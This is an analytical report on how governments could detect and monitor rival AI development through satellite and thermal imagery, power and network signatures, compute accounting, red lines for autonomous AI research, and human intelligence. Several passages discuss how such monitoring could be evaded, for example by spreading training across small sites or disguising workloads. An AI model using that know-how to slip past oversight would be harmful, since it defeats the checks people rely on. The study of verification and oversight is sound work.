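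The first was a 100-megawatt data center that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed disturbed earth in the right place. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel appears to have been nearing completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but its original schedule, which had the site running by the third quarter of 2025, also proved unrealistic. The images were a better guide to progress than the company's announcements.

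Analysts who learn of a site late can use archived images to follow its construction from the start. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before the announcement, already shows two fenced construction yards, though nobody looking at it then would have had much reason to suspect a data center. Images taken during construction may also show where the rows of servers will go, which the roof later hides.

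The second site was Colossus, an older data center in Memphis built by xAI, now SpaceXAI. The analyst identified three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, and the third looked about the same size as a 150-megawatt one, so the analyst inferred that it had a similar capacity. The utility's later announcements broadly confirmed this. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published expected capacity of 300.

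Overhead images also showed that xAI had exceeded its permission to generate power at Colossus. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began to remove the extra ones. A satellite image from October showed 12, so a rival could also count turbines by satellite, without the permission a plane would need to enter the country's airspace.

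The Federation of American Scientists concluded that satellite images are much better for tracking construction than for finding data centers, because the buildings can look too generic to identify without a lead. Its study considered only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. An intelligence service has its own satellites and can search more widely than a researcher who pays hundreds or thousands of dollars per image, but it still has to decide which buildings to examine closely.

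### What heat adds

Ordinary satellite cameras need sunlight and show the outside of a building. Thermal cameras detect the heat a building gives off, so they can help establish whether a finished data center is running. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, from the satellite company SatVu, describes how chillers, substations and cooling plants warm up when a site comes into use. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu can take thermal images by day or night at a resolution of 3.5 meters. The company says a larger fleet could eventually photograph a site up to 20 times a day.

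Frequent thermal images could show a site starting up or shutting down between the occasional photographs that analysts now use, and could draw attention to a supposed warehouse that gives off far too much heat. But SatVu sells these images, so its claims about them are not independent evidence. The Federation of American Scientists treats thermal imaging as a subject for future research. Heat also cannot show whether chips are training a model or serving customers, and other industrial sites, such as steel mills, give off a lot of heat too.

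### How small a site can be before it blends in

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, the cooling equipment begins to resemble that of many ordinary buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Very unusual on so small a building |
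| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers beside a container | Similar units serve 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10-megawatt data center stands out because it needs so much cooling for its size. It can fit into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

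The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from a program that Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to recognize data centers. The program identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

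A high success rate on known data centers does not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal in a search of a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of 10 million buildings would produce 10,000 false leads, and analysts would need other evidence to choose among them. Clymer's result supports the view that a large data center is recognizable when someone looks at it, which is easier than finding one among millions of buildings.

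Deliberate concealment makes the limit even less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. Seismic and acoustic sensors might help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be close to it, so they are of little use for a wide search.

### The same power holds more compute each year

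Satellites detect cooling and power equipment, so the smallest site they can find is best measured in megawatts. As chips become more efficient, more compute fits below that limit. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, a 10-megawatt site already holds about 12,000 H100-equivalents. If compute per watt grew 1.6 times a year, the same site would hold about 48,000 after three years, without more cooling equipment outside.

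Compute per watt is probably growing more slowly than 1.6 times a year. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months, which implies that compute per watt has grown about 1.43 times a year. At that rate, the 10-megawatt site would hold about 35,000 H100-equivalents after three years. OpenAI's growth in power and compute between 2023 and 2025 implies a rate of about 1.34, which would give 28,000.

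Chinese chips provide much less compute than Nvidia chips for the same power. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, 10 megawatts is enough for only about 4,800 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's projections for Horinger and the VNET site show no improvement in compute per watt through 2027. A covert project that relied on Huawei chips would therefore need larger sites, or more of them, than one with smuggled Nvidia chips. Better algorithms could reduce the compute either project needed.

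### Electricity records

A data center uses a lot of electricity at a fairly steady rate, day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utility records could therefore reveal a site that looks ordinary in satellite images. The two methods fail for different reasons, so an address that looks suspicious in both deserves more attention than one that looks suspicious in only one.

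Too many sites would look suspicious from the records alone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, which probably leaves out many in China. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. A 0.1-megawatt data center would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

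The more serious problem is that a government can require its own utilities to hand over records, but not a rival's. It would need an inspection agreement or spies to get the rival's records. The records would also miss electricity that a site generates for itself, as Colossus does in part with its gas turbines. Large turbines are visible from above, so satellites can look for them at big sites that avoid the grid. Smaller sites can generate their own power with less risk of being spotted this way.

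### Training spread over many sites

So far, a rival training a frontier model has had good reason to put its chips in one place, where they can exchange data quickly. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while, then combine its results with other sites' results. The sites need to communicate much less, so ordinary internet connections can be enough.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer who hides from regulators by using only sites of up to 16 H100-equivalents, the reporting threshold in one proposed AI treaty. Given two years, 625 such sites with about $441 million of hardware could match the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B, a large open model from 2024. Matching the compute of GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, would take 2,880 sites and $2.3 billion.

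The model would be worse than expected from those totals, because each site has limited memory and the developer would have to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the 2,880 sites would produce a model only as good as one trained with 29% of GPT-5's compute in a single, well-run cluster. Using 4,706 sites would cost about $1.5 billion more and increase this effective compute by only about a tenth.

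These projections go well beyond what anyone has publicly demonstrated. The largest published training run of this kind used about a hundredth as much compute as the larger simulated runs, and Rahman took the main efficiency factors from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model. Rahman considers the basic finding robust but is much less sure of the numbers for the largest runs.

A state could hide much larger sites than that from satellites. A 10-megawatt site with chips like those at Colossus 2 holds about 750 times Rahman's limit. Running at 30% of its peak speed, it could match the computation used to train GPT-5 in about three and a half months, without distributed training. A whole frontier project would need far more compute, but much of it would go to separate experiments, which are easier to divide among sites than one training run. Satellites' limited ability to detect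 individual buildings is therefore a serious weakness even if distributed training works less well than Rahman expects.

Satellites alone may not find a project spread over many small sites, but such a project is easier to discover in other ways because it needs more chips for the same result and more people to buy, install and maintain them. Rahman recommends a chip registry with location checks, short-notice inspections, limits on the memory of unregistered clusters, and rewards for whistleblowers. Monitoring internet traffic would help little, because encryption hides the content and the volume can be modest.

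Most of these measures are weaker against a government than against a company. Rahman rates the registry and whistleblower programs highly effective against private developers, but rates the registry medium and whistleblower programs low against states. Inspections and registries depend on a rival's cooperation. Without it, an intelligence service would have to follow purchases and find people willing to talk. If a rival divided a million H100-equivalents among 100 sites, each site might look ordinary from above, but the rival would have to equip and staff all 100 without a leak.

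## Telling a dangerous project from ordinary AI business

After analysts find a data center and estimate its size, they still have to work out who is using it and for what. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster that can run either training or inference. Its operators planned the power supply for training because training makes the heaviest demands, so the electrical equipment would look the same whichever use they intended.

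The user of a site may not be its owner either. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI, so a rival watching a SpaceX site could be looking at Anthropic's work. Even in an open country, it is hard to tell how much compute a tenant has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies partly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests several possible explanations for the gap, such as cheaper chips or capacity that arrived late in the year. Its estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.7 million.

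### How laboratories divide their compute

A laboratory's total compute matters less than how much of it goes to research, because research produces the next model. The table shows approximate spending at two American laboratories, compiled by Epoch AI mostly from press reports. "Research" includes training. The 2025 figure for OpenAI's research is a projection, and its serving figure is what remains of a reported $16.3 billion bill.

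| Laboratory and year | Research | Serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion | $7.3 billion | 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

OpenAI's total spending on compute grew about 2.4 times between 2024 and 2025, but its research spending grew only 1.8 times. A rival who tracked the total would have overestimated the growth in research. The size of the largest training run would have been an even worse guide. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5's, even as OpenAI's research spending rose.

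A laboratory can also change how it splits compute between research and serving users without building anything. When a new image feature brought ChatGPT a surge of users in March 2025, OpenAI borrowed compute from its research division to serve them, according to the investment newsletter UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*. It could presumably move compute the other way too. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, roughly half of them for serving users. Switching that half to research would have added about 870,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much compute as all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Satellite images of the buildings would not have shown the switch, but OpenAI's customers would have noticed it.

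### Signs that could separate these uses

Several signs could help analysts tell a dangerous project from a commercial one, but the ones that reveal most about what the chips are doing are generally the hardest to see from outside.

| Sign | How well it discriminates | Visible without access? |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid swings in power draw | Well for one large training run, poorly for research | Not from satellites; requires a meter or detailed grid data |
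| Network traffic | Promising in principle, but unproven | Mostly no; interception may reveal traffic between sites |
| Capacity with no visible customers | Moderately | Partly, if the company's finances are public |
| Military guards or unusual security | Poorly | Often |
| Researchers who stop publishing | Moderately in China, poorly in the United States | Yes |

**Power draw.** A large training run has a distinctive pattern of power use. About once a second, thousands of chips pause to exchange results, then resume calculating at full power. During the pause, an H100's power draw drops almost instantly by about 80%, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on protecting the grid from such swings. Because the chips pause together, a site's demand can change by up to hundreds of megawatts within seconds (*Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data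 Centers*, 2026). Inference has no such shared pattern because users' requests arrive irregularly.

Because of this synchronization, training leaves data centers with less spare power than inference does. Operators can often install more servers than their power supply could support at full load, because the servers rarely all peak at once. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers that found about 21% spare power for inference, but only about 3% for training. The rhythm disappears in hourly measurements, where training looks like a large, steady industrial load, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026).

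Researchers can recognize training on individual chips very reliably. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases, in which someone had disguised the work in an unfamiliar way. A state that owns the chips also controls the software that reports the readings, so the method would need chips that protect the readings from tampering.

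With an outside probe, inspectors don't have to trust the owner's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models new to their program. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also put a probe on one H200, but used a program trained to recognise the owner's declared work and flag anything else. It detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This approach depends on an accurate baseline recording of the declared work, which inspectors would have to make on site. If the baseline is corrupted, the program can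 miss training while appearing to work normally.

Metering a whole building's power supply would require less access than putting a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this on simulated data. Their program detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody was trying to hide, using five minutes of readings taken at least twice a second. It falsely flagged 1% of the five-minute periods without a large training run, which would mean about three false alarms a day at a single site. Combining a full day's readings reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

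Results may be less clear in real data centers. The program detects a regular cycle, but some ordinary work also has one, such as running a model on a large batch of test questions. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real data center, partly because companies keep facility-scale measurements private.

The signal is even harder to read from the electricity grid. Equipment like EasyRider's, designed to protect the grid, spreads a sudden change in power over 30 seconds or more, which would hide a one-second rhythm. Other equipment can produce misleading signals. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (2026) reports that the utility Dominion noticed an oscillation lasting about two hours in an area full of data centers, and that it came from one facility's backup power units. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a drop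 in computing work and a switch to backup power can look identical at the grid connection, at least in a simple model. Satellites can't replace grid measurements, because even 20 thermal images a day, the maximum SatVu hopes for, would leave more than an hour between images.

All these methods are meant to detect training, but AI systems doing research would spend much of their time on inference. They would also run many small experiments, each with its own pattern of activity. In the simulation, one large training run used 90% of the power available for AI work, and small training jobs were part of the background that the program had to ignore. A site devoted to automated research could therefore look much like a busy commercial one.

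Training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. Denain and Wu note that reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from the results, consists largely of inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules as the two kinds of work converge.

**Network traffic.** Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot's questions and answers need very little. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using this difference to prevent training. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve text to users but could not efficiently join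 a large training run.

That would restrict the chips' owner, though, and isn't a way to monitor a rival from a distance. Nobody seems to have published tests of network traffic comparable to those on power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checking a cluster's declared work against its internal traffic as an unsolved research problem. Most of this traffic never leaves the building, so an intelligence service would need to get inside or break into the network. If a rival trained one model across several sites, the service might intercept the traffic between them, but encryption would hide the content. Inference for automated research could also stay within one site.

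**Capacity with no visible customers.** Analysts can estimate how much compute a company needs to serve its users and ask what it does with the rest. This could reveal automated research, which uses compute without bringing in customers. For example, Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025 and a reported gross margin of 40%, so Epoch AI infers that it spent about $2.7 billion on serving users. Subtracting that from its reported compute bill of $6.8 billion leaves $4.1 billion, which is also what it reportedly spent on training its models. This match is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because all these figures come from reporting by The Information.

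The result also depends heavily on the margin. If an outsider had guessed 20%, the research estimate would have been $3.2 billion, and at 60% it would have been $5 billion. Many Chinese developers don't publish such figures, and revenue is a poor guide to the use of free products. The remainder also includes many harmless activities, since a large technology company may use its chips to recommend videos or choose advertisements. A state could also build ahead of demand, as in the earlier example of a stockpile for a national cloud service.

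A sudden drop in service to customers might be more revealing, since a laboratory that moved its chips to research would have to serve fewer people, raise prices or limit use. But growing demand can have the same effect. UncoverAlpha reports five major outages at Anthropic in March 2026 and attributes them to demand growing faster than capacity. Analysts would need to know whether the laboratory had gained users or cut the number of chips serving them.

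**Guards and unusual security.** Satellites can often detect fences, checkpoints and military vehicles, but any owner of a large AI data center would want to protect the billions of dollars' worth of equipment inside. Companies also have reason to guard their model weights, which are an attractive target for foreign spies. If companies improved their security, as many experts advise, ordinary laboratories would look more like secret military projects.

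A change in a site's security may be more informative than the level of security. If soldiers arrived at a site that had private guards, that would be a good reason to investigate it, but not enough to identify its purpose. A government that expected sabotage would have a defensive reason to protect its data centers, even if they were only serving customers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore go too far in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* when they argue that a state would confirm its hostile intentions by hardening its AI projects against sabotage while refusing transparency and negotiation.

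If several leading researchers in one field suddenly stopped publishing, they might have joined a secret project. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific papers as part of its nuclear monitoring, and Scher thinks governments could readily do the same for AI. Anyone with access to the papers could do this monitoring.

American companies keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so silence from their researchers means little. Silence would be more unusual in China, where most laboratories still publish code and weights, but a Chinese company could also go quiet to protect its profits. Silence is most useful when it identifies a group of people whose new employer or location an intelligence service can then investigate. It doesn't show which data center they use, and it will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research.

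### Why research is harder to monitor than hardware

Governments could face this problem even if they agreed to restrict AI research and allowed inspections. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help them check compliance. Seventeen of these, including resident auditors, code reviews and software that monitors employees, apply to organizations or chips that a government has already declared. Only eight aim to uncover or prevent covert projects, and some of those, such as international search warrants, also need the suspected government's cooperation.

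Inspectors counting chips have a fairly clear task, because a chip is the same object whatever its owner plans to do with it, but research restrictions depend on the purpose and content of the work. If an agreement banned all new training, inspectors could look for signs that chips were being used for training rather than inference. Scher expects most realistic rules to be harder to enforce this way. An agreement might, for example, allow experiments that make models safer but ban those that make them more capable. Both kinds of experiment could use the same chips in the same way, so inspectors could not tell them apart with a power meter.

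Inspectors would therefore need to examine the work itself. AI programs could screen a laboratory's code for forbidden methods, or check its models' inputs and outputs for signs of AI research. Many companies already screen their models' conversations for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list. Proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covered everything would be harder. The screening would have to cover nearly every relevant cluster, including small ones, because research and inference can both require relatively few chips.

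Research does leave some larger traces. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers have to test the promising ones with more compute, and these larger tests are easier to detect. A covert project might also want to use its discoveries in a large training run at a declared site, where inspectors could notice an unfamiliar method. Both kinds of detection would work less well if the project had a large hidden site of its own.

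Automating AI research would make the task even harder. Today, a serious project needs both chips and expert researchers, so an intelligence service can look for either. Scher argues that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a project will need only the chips. A government can interview a scientist or offer a reward for information, but copies of an AI system are much easier to hide than people.

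### Whether anyone could see a red line being crossed

For deterrence to work, states need some idea of which activities would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues propose intelligence recursion as one red line for MAIM. David Abecassis disputes this in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where he and Scher work.

Abecassis argues that a useful red line must be clear, observable, and impossible to avoid on the way to the forbidden outcome. He thinks recursion comes too late to serve as one, because AI systems that can write software on their own may already be close to automating AI research. A state could also approach the line in many small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. It wouldn't need to build a model specifically for AI research, since a better programming model would probably be better at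 that too. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, when even developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do and can improve it considerably after its main training.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is a specific activity because it is fully autonomous, unlike today's research, in which AI assists people. They add that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. If that time proved too short, inspections and other transparency measures could support earlier red lines.

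Their distinction is clear in principle, but a rival could not tell from any of the five signs when a laboratory had crossed it. A laboratory where people approve every experiment and one where AI systems approve them could use the same chips, draw similar power and employ the same staff. A rival would probably need internal records or someone inside to tell them apart. A large amount of compute with no visible customers would be suspicious, but it would not show how autonomous the research was.

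Commercial plans make the line harder to use. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, a state that treated recursive self-improvement as grounds for sabotage would be threatening a commercial company's main goal, and the company's preparations would look like ordinary product development.

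Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have not said how destructive it would have to be. No rival has tested the limit by taking down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce vague standards such as "reasonable" behavior. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some terms, including "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), would be too vague, and they want states to clarify their limits through continuing talks.

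This is a good answer to the complaint that the line is unclear, but a weaker one to the complaint that nobody can see it. Everyone would notice an attack that took down the power grid, even if they disagreed about how to respond, but a recursion could begin without any event visible from outside. Ambiguity might still make a cautious government hold back, because it wouldn't know how much its rival could see, but the ambiguity wouldn't help the rival tell whether the government had held back.

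Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose obtaining them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis considers this circular, because a threat to attack recursion is convincing only if the state making it can detect recursion, and it needs the inspections to do that. The objection is not conclusive, since a state could threaten to act on suspicion alone, and its rival might accept inspections to avoid a mistaken attack. But the state would then be threatening projects that might be harmless. Inspectors would also need access to code, records and the content of AI systems' work, because a meter that detects training could miss recursion.

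Abecassis would instead draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers, both of which are much easier to observe. A limit of one million H100-equivalents at a single site, for example, would be fairly practical to check by satellite. But Colossus 2 already exceeds it, so the United States would have to shut down part of a commercial data center to comply. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues want to avoid that delay by targeting only the most dangerous work, which is much harder to distinguish from ordinary business.

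## Employees, recruits and defectors as sources

A laboratory employee can often provide information that satellites and power meters cannot. An engineer may know whether a cluster is training a model or serving customers, which new method improved the last model, how an unreleased model scored on internal tests, what the company plans to build next, and whether people or AI systems are directing the research.

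A foreign service that recruits someone at an AI company may still have no source on the company's most advanced work, because laboratories increasingly keep their own staff apart. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

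### How inside information gets out

A recruited agent stays in the job and reports secretly to a foreign intelligence service, which can ask follow-up questions and compare the answers over months. A defector leaves for good and can explain a project in depth, but learns nothing new afterwards, and that knowledge goes out of date quickly in a field that changes every few months. A whistleblower reports danger or wrongdoing, usually to a regulator, a journalist or the public, so a rival learns only what becomes public. People also reveal information unintentionally at conferences, in bars or in conversation with friends at other companies.

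Some people supply intelligence without ever knowing it. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reports that in September MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, said a research institution linked to China had paid for academic work on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and passed the findings to Chinese intelligence. MI5 suggested that the institution may have exploited more than 100 researchers in this way.

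Agents have traditionally spied for money, ideology or ego, or because someone had compromising information about them. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, RAND researcher and former CIA officer Thomas Mulligan (2026) argues that AI adds another motive, because many people who work on it are troubled by its dangers. He thinks some would respond to an appeal to help the West beat China. Others would worry more about human extinction, and would want to hear that only the United States can ensure that AI is developed safely. A Chinese recruiter could presumably make the same appeal on China's behalf.

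Mulligan also warns that case officers, who recruit and handle agents, may not know enough about AI to notice when someone tells them something valuable. He recommends basic AI training for all of them, with specialists at headquarters to handle the technical detail.

### The public record in the United States

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, committed the best-documented theft by an AI insider. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. They would have helped someone build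 a similar machine, but a foreign analyst would have learned much less from them about how capable Google's next model was.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. On August 20 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

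The espionage case failed largely on timing. Prosecutors had evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies, but it dated from the autumn of 2023, and he had finished uploading the files that April. Chhabria said at an earlier hearing that he could not infer Ding's intent in April from his actions months later (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

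Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Ding kept copying files for about eleven months. A trained agent with a government's help could probably do better, and would be less likely to end up in court. Prosecutions cover only the people investigators caught, so they are a poor guide to how many agents there are.

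In a more recent case, prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and former OpenAI engineer, of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that he has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government, and they are still investigating what he meant to do with hundreds of audio files on his computer.

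The same investigation describes attempts to get close to AI employees. A woman approached a Google AI engineer at a New York gym, said she came from a town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy. A member of that team estimated that suspected seduction attempts by spies had nearly doubled in a year. Some of that increase could come from employees reporting more, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their staff new advice about spies in 2026.

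Even a government with good access to the evidence can struggle to decide who is a spy. According to a CNN report cited by The Korea Daily, American agencies disagree about whether Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence officer or a private citizen whom the state had enlisted. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Three House committee chairmen have described her as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset. China calls the allegation unsubstantiated. She reportedly had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who says he does not believe she was a spy.

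Congress held two hearings on the threat in the summer of 2026. On June 25, David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee on China that Beijing combines human sources with hacking, academic collaboration and investment. In *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, Magnier (2026) quotes John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, as asking for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". Yang and others argued that treating everyone of Chinese descent as a suspect would make the country less secure.

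On July 21, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that AI companies had become prime targets and that American counterintelligence had fallen behind. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, partly blamed the shift of resources from tracking Chinese spies to counterterrorism after 2001. The White House has told agencies to help protect AI companies but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Prokerala reports that the Trump administration has disbanded the Justice and Commerce Departments' joint strike force against technology theft.

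In November, news outlets reported an American warning that China was mobilizing its agencies, companies and ordinary citizens to steal AI and chip technology. The Korea Daily's account relies on the Wall Street Journal and CNN and cites no official document. It includes a European agency's estimate that China has about 600,000 intelligence and security personnel, but that figure covers all of their work and does not show how many are trying to penetrate AI laboratories.

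The companies are taking the threat seriously. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. In its filing to sell shares, quoted by Constantin, Anthropic states that people have applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expects more to try. These measures make spying harder and would also help a company keep a secret from its own government or the public.

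### Western sources in Chinese laboratories

Far less is public about Western sources inside Chinese laboratories. There appears to be no public case comparable to Ding's, and Mulligan's article, which the CIA reviewed before publication, makes few claims about current operations. This lack of public information doesn't show whether Western services have several well-placed agents or none, since a service that had them would have good reason to keep them secret.

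In one older case, the FBI asked Anming Hu, a Chinese-born nanotechnology expert working in the United States, to spy for the American government. After he refused, the FBI kept him under surveillance for two years. Prosecutors charged him with fraud and false statements over his work in China. The jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted him, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. Scientists with contacts in both countries are natural sources on Chinese research, but cases like Hu's give them a reason to avoid American officials.

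China has also made its researchers harder to meet. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Such limits reduce careless talk as well as recruitment. If the authorities suddenly stopped one group of researchers from traveling, that could itself be a clue about its work.

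Inside China, surveillance makes any meeting with an agent dangerous. Mulligan expects AI to make this worse. Watching a trained intelligence officer used to take several teams of people, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. AI can now search recordings from many cameras for suspicious patterns, including long after a meeting.

### Insiders who speak openly

Some employees make their concerns public, and a foreign service can learn from them without recruiting anyone. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the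 problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but the dispute affects monitoring either way. Safety researchers and outside evaluators are among the people most likely to notice a dangerous jump in capability. If they become more cautious about what they say, the public and foreign governments that rely on open sources will learn less.

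China probably gains more from this kind of openness than the United States does. An American employee who resigns in protest can talk to reporters and find another job, whereas a Chinese employee on a state-backed project would risk prison. Rahman gives whistleblower programs against states a low rating because of a similar concern.

### The arithmetic of secrecy

A secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. Suppose each of *n* people has the same yearly chance *p* of exposing a project, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them exposes it within a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, a project with 500 people has a 99% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 50 people has a chance of about 40%.

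| People who know | 1% each per year, after one year | 1% each per year, after three years | 0.1% each per year, after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | Over 99.9% | 39% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 1% |

The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real rate for AI projects. As the last column shows, if the rate were 0.1%, a project of 500 people would be about as safe as a project of 50 is at 1%.

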